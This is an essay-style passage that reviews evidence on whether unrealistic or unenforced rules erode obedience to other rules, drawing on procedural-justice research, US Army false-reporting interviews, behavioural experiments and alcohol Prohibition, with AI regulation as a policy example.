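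The break-even fall of 39 points shrinks if the damage reaches more neighbouring rules, or more important ones. With ten neighbours instead of one, a fall of 3.9 points in each is enough to cancel the gain. With only one neighbour that prevents 2,000 units, the break-even fall is 9.75 points. Robinson and Darley fear for criminal law as a whole, so the 39-point figure does little to answer them.

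The example also assumes that every firm causes the same harm, but often the worst firms are the ones that disobey. Suppose the worst five firms together cause 200 units of harm, the next 35 cause 600 and the other 60 cause 200. If only those 60 obey the strict rule, it prevents 160 units. If all but the worst five obey the lax rule, it prevents 240, so the strict rule prevents less harm even if disobedience does not spread to other rules.

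Customers can also move to firms that ignore the strict rule. If a quarter of the obedient firms' business moves this way, the rule prevents 360 units instead of 480, and the break-even point drops from 39 points to 15. This could easily happen with nudifiers, since a user who finds one site closed can try another.

Partial obedience is sometimes worse than having no rule. Depoorter and Tontrup cite work by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, who found that an unenforced ban on insider trading can leave law-abiding people worse off than no ban, probably because honest traders obey it and only the cheats trade on inside information.

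However, the example leaves out partial compliance. Some smokers in the bistro seem to have smoked less even though others carried on. If each of the 40 disobedient firms cut its harm by just 2 units, the strict rule would prevent 560 units of harm, and the break-even point would rise to 55 points.

### Who calls a rule unrealistic

These calculations depend on forecasts of how many firms will obey, and the forecasts often come from the firms themselves. A company that would have to pay to comply has a reason to call a rule unworkable. Bilz and Nadler describe the "public choice" theory of law, in which interest groups compete over rules for financial gain. Drug companies, for example, support or oppose regulations depending on how they affect profits.

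Such a forecast can also be self-fulfilling. A trade association that convinces its members nobody will comply could push them into Acemoglu and Jackson's low-compliance state.

Firms with a motive to exaggerate their complaints may still be right. EU lawmakers themselves softened the AI Act's demand for error-free data, which suggests that the complaints had some merit. Firms can also be biased in favour of strict rules, because a firm that already meets a strict standard may welcome a rule that its rivals can't meet.

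Bilz and Nadler note that people find a source more persuasive when it goes against its usual position, as when George Ryan, a Republican governor, halted executions in Illinois. By the same test, a company's complaint about a rule is weak evidence that the rule is unrealistic, and an admission by one of the rule's campaigners that firms can't meet it is much stronger evidence. Markéta Gregorová's assurance that most AI providers already had safeguards against nudification should also carry somewhat less weight, since she helped write the ban.

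## The view that rule-making and enforcement do the damage

Judges in a Chicago traffic court used to dismiss the case of anyone who turned up in person, because they thought the trip was punishment enough for a minor offence. The drivers paid nothing and got no record, but Tom Tyler found them angry when he interviewed them. He explains in *Obeying the Law in America* that they had wanted to present their evidence and hear a decision on it.

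People who hold the third view think unrealistic rules do harm in much the same way. They expect an authority to lose more respect over a mild rule that officials apply unevenly, or don't mean, than over a strict rule that they administer well.

### Obeying laws one disagrees with

Tyler distinguishes two ethical reasons for obeying a law. People may think the forbidden act is wrong, or they may think the authority that forbids it is legitimate. A driver who finds a speed limit absurd may still keep to it because she accepts the council's right to set it. Tyler reports that nearly every American accepts a duty to obey even laws they consider mistaken.

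Tom Tyler's main evidence is a telephone survey reported in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Interviewers spoke to 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and to 804 of them again about a year later. They asked how often people broke everyday laws such as those on speeding and littering, how wrong they thought it was, how likely they were to get caught, and how obliged they felt to obey. Moral views had the strongest influence on obedience, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of getting caught.

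Tyler finds that when people judge a procedure, they usually care most about having a say before officials decide, getting consistent and unbiased decisions, being treated with respect, and dealing with officials who are honest with them and take their needs into account. People who disagree about which outcome would be fair tend to agree much more about these criteria.

An unrealistic rule can fail on all of these counts. Lawmakers may ignore the people who told them nobody could comply. Enforcers may single out a few offenders among thousands, as critics said they did under Prohibition. Officials may insist that people are following the rule when everyone knows they aren't. An equally strict rule could avoid all this if it were made fairly and administered honestly.

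### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

In the Chicago survey, people who respected the authorities reported breaking fewer laws. Bowers and Robinson point out in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* that law-abiding people may simply be more inclined to see the system as fair. People with little faith in the courts may also be more willing to admit their offences. Interviewing people twice reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

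Tyler also cites a 1997 study in which people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months. But Bowers and Robinson suggest that officers may be politer to contrite suspects, who might have stayed out of trouble anyway. They add that in some poor and minority neighbourhoods crime fell sharply in the same years that heavy-handed policing was said to cause a backlash. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen further with gentler policing.

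Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the research on policing and found no convincing proof that fair treatment makes people obey the law more, much the same conclusion they had reached in 2017. They did find encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with an emphasis on fairness improves citizens' opinions of the police. They recommend fair treatment for its own sake and expect only modest gains in obedience. According to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017), Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in several other fields had already given reformers enough evidence to act on.

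Newer work has not settled the argument. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) followed 617 people in Baltimore, mostly in high-crime areas, through three rounds of interviews. Those who thought the police fair in one round were hardly more likely to feel bound to obey them in the next. There was some sign of the reverse, since people who felt bound to obey in the second round thought the police fairer in the third. By contrast, Posch's *Procedural justice theory* analysed a randomised trial in Scotland and several experiments with online volunteers, and concluded that fairness does play a central causal role.

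Most likely, fair treatment improves people's opinion of an authority but does less, perhaps much less, to change their conduct. Nearly all this research is about police officers and citizens who meet face to face. A company that deals with a regulator mostly through lawyers and forms may care less about courtesy and more about whether its competitors get the same treatment.

### Fair procedure against just content

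Robinson and Darley argue that law loses influence when it condemns the wrong things. Tyler instead attributes the damage to how rules are made and enforced. Bowers and Robinson compare the two views, though Robinson is a party to the dispute. They say that law gains moral credibility from just results, and legitimacy from fair decisions and professional enforcement. Moral credibility and legitimacy usually rise and fall together, and a loss of either could spread disobedience.

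Tyler's and Robinson's views predict different results when lawmakers consult everybody and explain themselves, then pass a rule that most people think unjust, and inspectors enforce it evenly. On Tyler's view, many people will obey the rule and keep obeying the same authority's other rules. On Robinson's view, people learn from every penalty under the rule that the law is a poor guide to right and wrong.

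Bowers and Robinson conclude that a system should put moral credibility ahead of legitimacy in the rare cases where it must choose between them. They think opinions about procedure are easier to sway, because trials differ greatly between otherwise similar Western countries, whereas people across cultures largely agree on which crimes are worse. Procedure is also easier to fake. A courteous officer can stop someone because of his race and leave him thinking the stop was fair, and people value a chance to speak even if it has no effect on the decision. So an authority might keep its legitimacy for some time with a sham consultation, which weakens the hope that fair procedure will expose bad rules.

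Tyler's own survey gives Robinson some support, since moral views mattered more in it than legitimacy. So do the experiments in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, three of which tested both ideas at once. In one, 608 people read about police who fined a peaceful protester. The researchers varied whether readers were likely to share his cause and whether the police were known for fairness or for corruption and bias. Readers likely to share his cause were less willing to obey those police in future (4.80 against 5.34 on a seven-point scale). The police's reputation made no difference to willingness to obey, but it did affect how legitimate readers thought the police were (4.10 against 3.48). The pattern was the same among 272 people with criminal records, and in a milder case about a man who had no permit to hand out his fliers about littering.

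Each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to obey, so the better reputation should have raised willingness by about 0.3 points, but it did not raise it at all. Either legitimacy matters less than the correlation suggests, or a short description of a police force is too weak a substitute for experience of it. The study also measured only what participants said they would do.

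### Pretence in the US Army

The best case for the third view comes from the US Army, where people at every level pretended that its rules were being kept. In 2002 Leonard Wong of the US Army War College added up the training that the Army required of company commanders and found that they had 256 days to complete 297 days of it. Ten years later the Army's inspector general looked at companies in the deployment cycle at 16 locations and found that the companies could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of them.

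Many of the tasks were easy, such as a 15-minute online course, but nobody could complete them all because headquarters kept adding requirements and seldom dropped any.

For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) held discussions with scores of officers about how they coped, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by insisting that they had never filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they would start to talk of "fudging" or "checking the box" and give examples. In some squads the smartest soldier took the online course nine times, once for each member. One unit gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted that as the quarter's training on sexual assault.

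The neighbouring norm here is honest reporting. Officers who skipped the training broke one rule, then broke another by signing a statement that it had happened. The case that the requirements caused the false reports is strong, because 297 days of work do not fit into 256 and the Army rarely let units report that they had failed. This could happen without officers losing respect for any rule.

The people who received the reports knew the figures were unreliable. One staff officer at the Pentagon said that nobody believed the data, and another admitted he had sent in such figures himself.

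Officers also described false reports that had nothing to do with training. A captain told his superiors for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone moved them. Some units in combat did not report contact with the enemy, because each contact meant making a slide presentation. Another captain falsified a medical report after a bomb blast so that a lieutenant would not be evacuated during a handover between units. Wong and Gerras think that repeated signing numbs people until a false signature no longer feels like a moral choice, which psychologists call "ethical fading". They also warn that officers who have bent one standard use that to excuse bending others. An officer told them that people found it easier to accept the misuse of cash meant for local projects because they saw fraud and waste at every level of the Army.

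### How much weight the interviews can bear

Discussions like these are a good way to learn that a practice exists and how people justify it to themselves. The officers had little to gain by confessing, which makes their admissions more believable. But Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count false reports, so we can't estimate from their study what share of reports were false. They also did not compare these officers with officers who had manageable workloads.

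Without that comparison, it isn't clear that lies about training led to lies about vehicles or combat. Several of the other false reports were responses to separate unreasonable demands. One colonel's unit had to inspect 150 polling sites in Iraq, which he said nobody could possibly do. Overload could have produced each lie separately, with no spillover between them. The problem is also old. A War College study found inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, when a captain also blamed impossible demands.

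Some officers said there were reports they would not falsify. They said requests to evacuate the wounded were prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for. One officer took more care over anything his commander would read than over what went to staff. If these accounts are true, dishonesty spread mainly among reports that officers thought pointless. But they disagreed about which reports were pointless. Some saw no harm in hiding an accidental gunshot, while others called it a serious breach of discipline.

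### Honest shortfalls and pretended compliance

Unlike Robinson and Darley's view, the third view predicts that the harm to neighbouring norms depends on what officials do about failure and hardly at all on how demanding the rule is.

| | Officials accept honest reports of failure | Officials pretend that people comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious rule | Little harm | Much harm |
| Modest rule | Little harm | Much harm |

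If Robinson and Darley are right, an ambitious rule that people think unjust should do harm in both columns.

The Army had at least one modest rule that everyone pretended to keep. It required officers to meet with the people they evaluate within 30 days of the start of the rating period and then once a quarter, which would take a few hours a year. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly meetings hardly ever happen, and each year officers submit tens of thousands of forms with invented dates, making sure none falls on a weekend. This fits the lower right-hand cell, although the interviews can't separate the effect of these forms from that of all the others.

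The upper left-hand cell has less evidence behind it. Wong and Gerras advise commanders to aim for 100% and be satisfied when units report 85% on some requirements, which is close to what the 2002 figures allowed. They give no example of a unit that tried this. A fair test would let randomly chosen commanders accept honest shortfalls, then check something that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as whether the vehicles start.

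Accepting honest reports takes more than a change of tone, because a lone honest officer looks like a failure beside colleagues who all report 100%. Firms face the same problem. Suppose that admitting a shortfall costs a firm €20,000 in extra inspections, and that a false report costs it €100,000 if auditors find out. If they check one report in 20, lying costs €5,000 on average, so the firm lies. To make honesty cheaper, the regulator could audit more than one report in five or cut the cost of admitting a shortfall to below €5,000. Wong and Gerras similarly want the Army to use more sampling and audits and ask for fewer signatures.

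Honest reporting can also weaken compliance, a risk the third view tends to overlook. It shows everyone how many others are breaking the rule, and in Acemoglu and Jackson's model people who expect widespread law-breaking are more likely to break the law themselves. A regulator that announces that 60% of firms fall short may persuade some of the other 40% to stop trying. The size of this effect probably depends on what the firms already know about one another. In the Army, where officers and the staff above them all knew the figures were false, honest reports would have revealed little.

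## Experiments on whether disrespect for one rule reduces obedience to others

Experiments can provide the comparison that the Army interviews lacked. Researchers randomly assign some participants to encounter a bad rule, or to see someone break one, and then check whether they treat a different rule with less respect than the other participants do.

### Reading about unjust laws

To test the Flouting Thesis, Nadler asked 98 undergraduates to read six newspaper stories and told them she wanted their opinion of the journalism. Three of the stories were about law: the government's power to seize property, a change in income tax, and a bill that would let landlords search tenants' homes without a warrant. Some students, chosen at random, read versions that stressed the laws' benefits, and the others read versions that stressed the harm. A different experimenter then came in with what looked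 like a separate study and asked the students how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to do eight illegal things, such as speeding, copying software or eating something in a grocery store without paying.

Students who had read the hostile versions of the stories rated themselves more likely to break the law. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations, so about 66% of them scored above the other group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the stories made no difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large slightly less than one time in 20, so the result is only just statistically significant. When each offence was tested separately, only software copying showed a significant difference.

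The students did not guess that the two halves were connected, so they were unlikely to be trying to please the researcher. But they were about 19 years old, and they were predicting their own behaviour, which they did within the hour. In a pilot test, other students rated the "just" laws at 5.05 on a nine-point scale, almost exactly neutral, and the "unjust" ones at 2.95. This suggests that the hostile stories made people less law-abiding, rather than the favourable ones making them more so, but the study had no group that read neither version to confirm it.

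Nadler then measured something closer to conduct. She showed 228 students a television report about David Cash, an 18-year-old who walked away after seeing his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino bathroom. The friend murdered her. Each student then read one of two invented sequels, in which Cash either went to prison for a year or received no punishment.

Next, the participants acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had taken a shopping cart. Because he had two earlier felonies, a conviction meant life in prison. The evidence left no doubt that he had done it, and the judge told the jurors to apply the law whatever their sympathies. Anyone who voted "not guilty" was therefore disobeying the judge.

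The share of students who voted "not guilty" was almost the same whether they read that Cash went free (43%) or went to prison (41%). But the results for women and men went in opposite directions. Among women, 46% voted "not guilty" after the unjust ending and 32% after the just one, while the figures for men were 38% and 57%. Nadler had not expected this, and suggests that men who saw the system punish a man for his part in a crime against a girl felt freer to bend the rules afterwards. However, she split the sample by sex only after the overall comparison had found no effect, and dividing a null result in enough ways will usually produce a pattern by chance.

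She repeated the test online with 149 adults, average age 37, and this time men and women reacted alike. After the unjust ending, 39% voted "not guilty", compared with 16% after the just one and 24% among people who had read nothing about Cash. Differences that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But neither 39% nor 16% differs significantly from 24%, so it is again unclear whether the unjust ending lowered obedience or the just one raised it.

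Robinson and colleagues agree with her, but they point out another problem with the juror studies. People who read that Cash went free also rated the homeless man as less guilty. They may have done so because they found it hard to condemn a man over a shopping cart when somebody who abandoned a child had gone unpunished, and not because they thought less of the law.

### Stolen pens and coin tosses

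Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. A week after answering questions about their views on abortion, students read about a doctor on trial for an illegal late abortion. The researchers randomly varied whether the article ended in a conviction or an acquittal, and whether the trial was fair or rigged against the doctor by a stacked jury and a hostile judge. At the end, the students were supposed to drop their borrowed pens in a box. The researchers had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they knew who had kept one.

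After a guilty verdict, 25% of the students with strong pro-choice convictions kept their pen, compared with 4% of those without strong convictions. After an acquittal, the figures were 0% and 15%.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the groups were small. Judging by the published totals and test results, the 25% was three students out of 12, and the 4% was one out of 28. Overall, 10% of students kept a pen after reading of a conviction and 9% after reading of an acquittal. Students without strong views took more pens after the acquittal than after the conviction, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers also excluded 20 students with strong pro-life views because there were too few to fill the groups.

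Whether the trial was fair made no significant difference to pen theft, contrary to what Tyler's work would suggest. But only 11 pens went missing, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

In a second experiment, 106 adults took part online. Some wrote about a time when someone else's immoral act made them angry. Others wrote about getting angry when they couldn't finish a task, or about an ordinary Tuesday. Everyone then tossed a coin at home and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 extra. If everyone had been honest, about half would have reported tails. Instead, 76% of those who had recalled an immoral act reported tails, compared with 63% of those who had recalled a frustration and 60.5% of those who had described their Tuesday.

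Mullen and Nadler compared each group with 50%, and only the 76% differed significantly. The comparison between the groups matters more. The rates were 76% of 25 people and 60.5% of 43, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. The experiment, which did not involve law, is therefore weak evidence that remembering another person's wrongdoing makes people cheat.

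### Extreme sentences

Robinson and colleagues used real court cases. They first asked 59 people how far they agreed with eight statements about what they would think or do. The statements covered, for example, whether they would hand in a gun they found in an alley, go back to pay a restaurant bill they had forgotten, or take a law against an act as a sign that the act was wrong.

Then the participants read seven cases. In one, a court gave 50 years to a 19-year-old who had reasonably believed that the girl he slept with was 18. In another, a man got eight years for importing seafood in plastic instead of cardboard. In a third, a diplomat's son who had committed several rapes went unpunished. The researchers asked the participants to imagine living under a system that had produced all seven results and to answer the eight questions again. The average answer fell from 6.2 to 5.3 on a nine-point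 scale.

Asking the same questions twice can lead people to change their answers, so the researchers ran a second version with 207 people who each answered only once. They randomly assigned participants to read either the seven extreme cases or seven in which the sentence was close to what most people thought fair. Those who read the extreme cases averaged about 5.1, and the others about 5.75. This is the fairest comparison in the study, and the gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the drop of 0.9 in the first version. The largest difference was on whether a life sentence shows that the prisoner's crime was heinous (5.35 against 6.59). On one question, whether a ban on false online comments shows that posting them is wrong, the people who had read the extreme cases put slightly more trust in the law.

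The 0.7-point difference is not trivial, but it measures what people think they would do in an imaginary country with terrible courts. That may be a poor guide to whether a few bad rulings change how they behave in their own country. Robinson and colleagues admit that they measured intentions, and expect the law's reputation to matter mainly in borderline cases. They also suggest that the restaurant answers might reflect a fear of going back and confessing under such arbitrary courts. A rule that nobody enforces would not create that fear.

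One study tried to test the idea on people with real experience of the courts. It used 141 respondents to a national telephone survey who had recently been a juror or witness in a criminal case, or lived with someone who had. Those who thought their local courts handled crime well were more willing to rely on the courts in future. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) object in *Putting Desert in Its Place* that respondents might have rated their courts on how fairly judges treated them rather than on whether the sentences were just.

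### Attempts to find the effect again

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein thought the cases in these experiments were too extreme to show how ordinary disagreement with the law affects people. They asked 530 people what they believed the maximum sentence was for each of 17 crimes and what it should be, and used the difference to measure dissatisfaction. They then gave everyone Nadler's questionnaire about minor offences.

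People who were more dissatisfied were slightly more willing to break the law. The correlation was 0.1 in one half of the sample, which could be chance, and 0.22 in the other half, which had earlier read crime stories with more detail about the offenders' remorse and risk of reoffending. In that second half, dissatisfaction accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness to offend. Dissatisfaction may not be the cause, since people who already break laws have a reason to dislike the penalties.

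Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein ran two randomised experiments, with 236 and 289 people. Some participants read about sentences close to what the public thought fair, and others read about absurd ones. In the first experiment, a man who stole a T-shirt, apologised and paid for it got ten years. The researchers found no significant difference in willingness to break the law or to cooperate with it. They supposed that the sentences had not been shocking enough, so in the second experiment they raised the T-shirt thief's sentence to 20 years. The difference was still not significant, and if anything, people who had read the most irrational sentences were the least willing to offend, scoring 17.6 on a 100-point scale against 21.2 for those who had read the fair ones. The researchers wonder whether a state that gives 20 years for stealing a T-shirt frightens people.

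They also tested how long any effect lasts, using Nadler's stories with law students at Vanderbilt University. One group read about the unjust laws, another read about David Cash going free, and a third read nothing. About half of each group filled in the questionnaire straight away, and the rest seven to ten days later. Higher scores mean more willingness to break the law.

| What the students read | Score straight away | Score 7 to 10 days later |
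|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Unjust laws | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Cash goes free | 37.9 | 35.2 |

The immediate rise of about three points was statistically significant. It supports Nadler's original finding and adds a comparison group that read no stories, which her study lacked. A week later the rise had nearly disappeared, but each figure came from between 22 and 39 students, so the study could easily have missed a lasting effect of a point or two. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also acknowledge that Robinson's theory is about people who hear of injustice repeatedly, not just once.

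*Empirical Desert and Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2014) answers a critical reply by Robinson and two co-authors. According to Slobogin, Robinson expects people to become noticeably less obedient whenever the law regularly departs from what ordinary people think is deserved, while Slobogin expects this only from "significant, continuous and highly publicized departures".

The experiments support Slobogin's position somewhat better than Robinson's. The effect appeared with seven real and outrageous cases and disappeared with invented ones, although the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too. Robinson's claim that even slight changes matter depends partly on the average falling from 6.2 among people who had read no cases to 5.75 among those who had read fair ones and 5.1 among those who had read extreme ones. But the people who had read no cases were recruited separately, not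 randomly assigned, and were answering about their own country's courts rather than an imaginary country's, so the drop from 6.2 to 5.75 is weak evidence.

### Watching other people break a rule

People may also stop following a rule because they see others break one, even if they don't object to any law. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) cites two such findings from outside the laboratory. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) showed that graffiti and other signs of disorder made littering and theft more likely. Gulino and Masera (2023) found that local corruption scandals made supermarket customers more likely to steal.

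The supermarket finding is valuable because it concerns real theft by ordinary shoppers, but it does not show why they stole. People learn from a corruption scandal that others break rules, and the scandal also gives them a reason to despise the officials who make the rules. The result would therefore fit imitation and Robinson's theory equally well.

Neither finding shows how different two rules can be before the effect disappears, so Goerg and colleagues tested this at a laboratory in Berlin. They showed people six dice on a screen, with one marked. The rule was to report the number on the marked die, but people earned whatever number they reported in euros, with no penalty for lying.

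The researchers then brought in 278 new people and showed each of them what one earlier participant had done. By chance, about half saw an honest report and half saw a lie. Each newcomer then did one of three tasks:

- the same die task;
- a task with dots on a screen, where the rule was to say which side had more dots, but the wrong answer often paid better;
- a task in which they walked a figure across the screen, where the rule was to wait at five red lights, but every second of waiting cost money.

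The researchers asked 48 other students to rate how far each rule was from the die rule, instead of judging this themselves. The students rated the dots rule as closer than the red-light rule.

| Task | Rule broken after seeing an honest report | Rule broken after seeing a lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same die task | 64% | 84% | 20.6 points |
| Dots (similar rule) | 52% | 72% | 19.7 points |
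| Red lights (distant rule) | 55% | 61% | 6 points |

These figures imply that, among people who would have kept a given rule after seeing an honest report, seeing a lie led about 56% to break the die rule and 42% to break the dots rule, but only 13% to break the red-light rule. The first two differences are statistically significant, but the six-point difference for the red-light rule is not. The paper gives different p-values for that difference, 0.18 in its introduction and 0.51 in its results.

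So a breach of one rule spread almost at full strength to a similar rule and hardly at all to a distant one. But these estimates are imprecise. With about 46 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is close to 20 points either way, so the true effect on the red lights could be zero or as large as the effect on the dots. On its own, this would be weak evidence that similarity matters.

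### Tax evasion and pens

Goerg and colleagues also tested the idea on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They hired 99 workers to catalogue books for a university library, at a flat fee of €30. For the first 25 minutes, some collected information from newspaper articles or biographies about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it. The rest either started on the books or worked from biographies that left out the tax evasion. The workers then catalogued books alone for two and a half hours, next to a bin of 20 pens they did not need.

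Among workers who used the newspaper articles, 32% took at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who went straight to the books. Among those who used the biographies, 25% took a pen if the text mentioned the tax evasion, and none did if it didn't. In all, 14 of the 49 workers who read about tax evasion stole pens, compared with one of the other 50. Goerg and colleagues estimate the increase at 21 to 32 percentage points. This is the clearest effect in any of these experiments, and the workers actually stole, though the pens were very cheap.

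Reading about tax evasion did not make the workers lazier. The two groups who had read about it catalogued 105 and 111 books on average, compared with about 103 for the others. Other people surveyed by the researchers rated the rule against tax evasion as closer to the rule against stealing at work than to the rule about working hard. The pattern therefore matches the laboratory result.

The difference between theft and effort has other possible explanations. Working hard is a matter of degree, unlike taking a pen, so people might find it harder to notice when they break a rule about it. Reading about rich people who evade tax could also make a worker on €30 feel entitled to a little extra. That resentment might lead to theft without changing how the worker sees rules.

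### Similar in what way?

The Berlin results suggest that disrespect spreads more readily between rules that ask for the same kind of restraint than between rules that only share a rule-maker. All three laboratory tasks had the same rule-maker and the same kind of participants, and no one enforced any of them, yet seeing a lie about a die hardly affected whether people obeyed the red lights. Theft of an employer's pens rose sharply in response to tax evasion, although the two rules have different makers and enforcers. In the pairs that were linked, the die and dots tasks both called for a truthful report, and tax evasion and pilfering both mean keeping something that belongs to somebody else.

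If this is right, when people openly ignore a rule, the other rules most at risk are those that demand the same sort of behaviour, whoever made them. But nobody in the experiment could get caught, so it could not show what people learn about an enforcer when cheating goes unpunished. This gap matters because one inspector may enforce quite different rules.

Disrespect for a rule also spreads to dissimilar rules once people have broken the original rule themselves. In a further experiment with 162 observers, Goerg and colleagues again showed people an honest or a dishonest die report and later tested them on the red lights, but this time some of them played the die game themselves in between. Of those players, 67% lied about the die if they had seen a lie, against 40% if they had seen an honest report. Those who had seen a lie also went through 79% of the red lights, against 61% for the others.

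For the other participants, the computer filled in the correct number and they could only confirm it. They went through 71% of the lights whichever report they had seen. Seeing someone else cheat does not seem to be enough to make people break a very different rule, but having cheated may be. Wong and Gerras suspected something similar when they wrote that repeated signing numbs officers to false signatures.

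This could make unrealistic rules more dangerous than the main result implies, because a rule that most people break turns most people into rule-breakers, and an impossible rule does so to everyone. But the people in Berlin chose to lie for money. Someone who tries to keep an impossible rule and fails hasn't made that choice, so there is little reason to expect her to start running red lights, though she might if she then hid the failure.

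The evidence that similarity limits spillover comes only from studies of visible rule-breaking. The experiments on injustice do not show this pattern. Stories about landlords and property seizures made students readier to copy software, and an abortion verdict may have led a few to keep a pen, though these rules have almost nothing in common. Injustice may damage respect for law in general, in which case it doesn't matter how alike two rules are. Or some of the effects may be flukes from small samples, and failed replications make that a real possibility.

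### From injustice to unenforceable rules

These experiments varied whether a law or a criminal sentence seemed just, or whether people saw somebody else behave badly. None varied whether anyone could enforce a rule or whether people were able to keep it. How much we can learn from them about unrealistic rules depends on what is wrong with the rule.

If officials punish people under an unrealistic rule, experiments on harsh laws and sentences suggest a small loss of respect that may not last long, unless outrageous cases keep occurring.

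The closest evidence on AI rules that officials never enforce comes from the stories in which a wrongdoer went free. Law students who read about David Cash, who had abandoned a child to a murderer, were slightly more willing to break the law that day but not a week later. Readers strongly wanted him punished, however. An unenforced ban on something people condemn almost as strongly, such as making nude images of a real person without consent, might provoke a milder version of the same reaction, but few people would feel that way about a missing label on an AI-generated picture.

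The Berlin tasks look like a better match, since nobody enforced those rules either. Even after participants saw an honest report, more than half of their responses broke the rule. But because the rules went unenforced for every participant, the experiment shows what happens when people see a breach, not what difference enforcement makes.

That evidence applies to unenforceable rules only if people can see the breaches, and many rules are unenforceable because breaches are hidden. If a judge forbids lawyers to draft with AI, the judge may never find out who does, but most other lawyers won't either, so they have no example to follow. By contrast, anyone can see that a nudifier site has stayed open after a ban. Publicity can also expose hidden breaches. The library workers stole after reading about celebrities breaking tax rules, which they had not seen for themselves.

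All the participants were individuals, mostly students and online volunteers, deciding about a few euros or a pen. Only the Vanderbilt researchers checked whether an effect lasted beyond a single session. A company may take months to decide whether to follow a rule, with advice from lawyers and much more money at stake. It may be less impressionable than a student, or more willing to copy a competitor who saves money by cheating.

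A better test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same die task, telling some people that reports will be checked and liars' pay docked, and others that the same rule applies but nobody can check. A third group could get a rule they can't keep, such as reporting the number on a die that disappears before anyone can read it. Nobody would see what anyone else did. Everyone would then do the dots task under identical conditions. If the people with the uncheckable rule lied more about the dots than those who expected checks, an unenforceable rule would have reduced obedience to another rule without injustice or bad examples. If the people with the impossible rule also lied more, the researchers could ask whether the cause was failing to keep the rule or having to pass off a guess as a report.

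## What alcohol Prohibition did to obedience to other laws

The people who lied in the Berlin dice experiment had only a few euros at stake, and the experiment was over within a day. Prohibition applied to the whole United States for almost 14 years, and large numbers of otherwise law-abiding people broke it. If unrealistic rules make people careless about other laws, the effect ought to show up in 1920s America.

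The ban took effect in January 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution and ended in December 1933. It covered making, selling and transporting any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol. Drinking itself stayed legal under federal law, and the ban had exceptions for medicine and religion.

Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so estimates of how far drinking fell are indirect. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, put alcohol consumption per head in 1934, the first year after repeal, at 37% of its 1910 peak, and report that alcohol had cost at least five times as much under the ban. The Depression explains part of the fall in drinking. Americans smoked about 15% fewer cigarettes in 1933 than in 1929, though cigarettes stayed legal. The 1934 figure also covers only legal sales, so it leaves out whatever people were still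 buying from bootleggers. García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, estimates that the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its earlier size as local law enforcement adjusted. On either figure, the ban cut drinking a good deal, but a large illegal trade continued.

### The Wickersham Commission

In 1929 Congress funded an inquiry into the enforcement of Prohibition and other laws, and President Herbert Hoover appointed eleven people to carry it out under George Wickersham, a former attorney general. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) contains the best-known official version of the claim that an unenforced rule damages other rules. The commissioners wrote that if officials failed to enforce Prohibition, the bad effects would reach "every side of administration, police, and law and order".

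The Commission did not think every badly enforced law weakened obedience to other laws. It expected very little spillover from poor enforcement of customs law, which it said would mainly cost the government revenue and hurt firms that had to compete with smugglers. Prohibition was different because it affected everyday policing, which most federal laws hardly touched.

The commissioners gave no figures for other crimes to support the passage's argument. They could hardly have done so, because the United States had no national crime statistics until 1930.

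The commissioners also disagreed about the remedy. Hoover (1931) said in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Report of the National Commission* that a large majority opposed repeal. Two of the eleven wanted to repeal the amendment outright, five wanted to revise it to allow some sales, and four wanted to give it a longer trial. So nine did oppose outright repeal, but seven wanted to loosen or end the ban.

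The Wickersham Commission said the damage to legal institutions had to be weighed against what Prohibition had achieved, above all the closing of the saloons, which few people wanted back. Its members could therefore believe that Prohibition was hurting respect for law and still want to keep some version of it.

### Overloaded courts

The Commission's best figures are on enforcement capacity. Liquor prosecutions in the federal courts increased sevenfold in the first five years of the ban. Nearly eight times as many Prohibition cases ended in 1930 as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914. This probably overstates the growth, because it compares a whole year's cases with those open at one time.

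Federal judges could not try everyone charged under Prohibition, so prosecutors offered light penalties to defendants who pleaded guilty. In the year to June 1930, more than eight-ninths of convictions came from guilty pleas. Across the federal courts, 41.4% of convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested city districts the figures were 6.3%, 5.0% and 3.9%. The commissioners noted that liquor gangs could treat the cost of protecting their employees as a business overhead.

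The Commission reported that other work suffered too, including civil cases, which were delayed. Lawyers complained that the federal courts had turned into police courts and lost their dignity. Professional criminals had once taken care to stay out of federal court, and the commissioners feared that this respect was disappearing. If so, criminals had less reason than before to avoid other federal crimes, which would be a spillover from Prohibition. But the Commission did not count those crimes.

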